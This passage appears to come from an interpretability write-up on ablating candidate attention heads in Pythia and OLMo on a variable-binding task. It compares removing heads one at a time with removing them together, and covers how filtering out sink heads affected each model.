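Xu recommends removing the chosen heads one at a time as well as together. In variable binding, removing all five candidates from Pythia raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them alone also helped. Four of the five were mainly sink heads. Filtering out sink heads revealed a useful group of heads in Pythia, but in OLMo it discarded the heads that mattered. Removing OLMo's five candidates separately showed that three helped the model, one hurt it and one made almost no difference. Removing heads one at a time can still miss those that compensate for each other's removal, such as Pythia's name movers.
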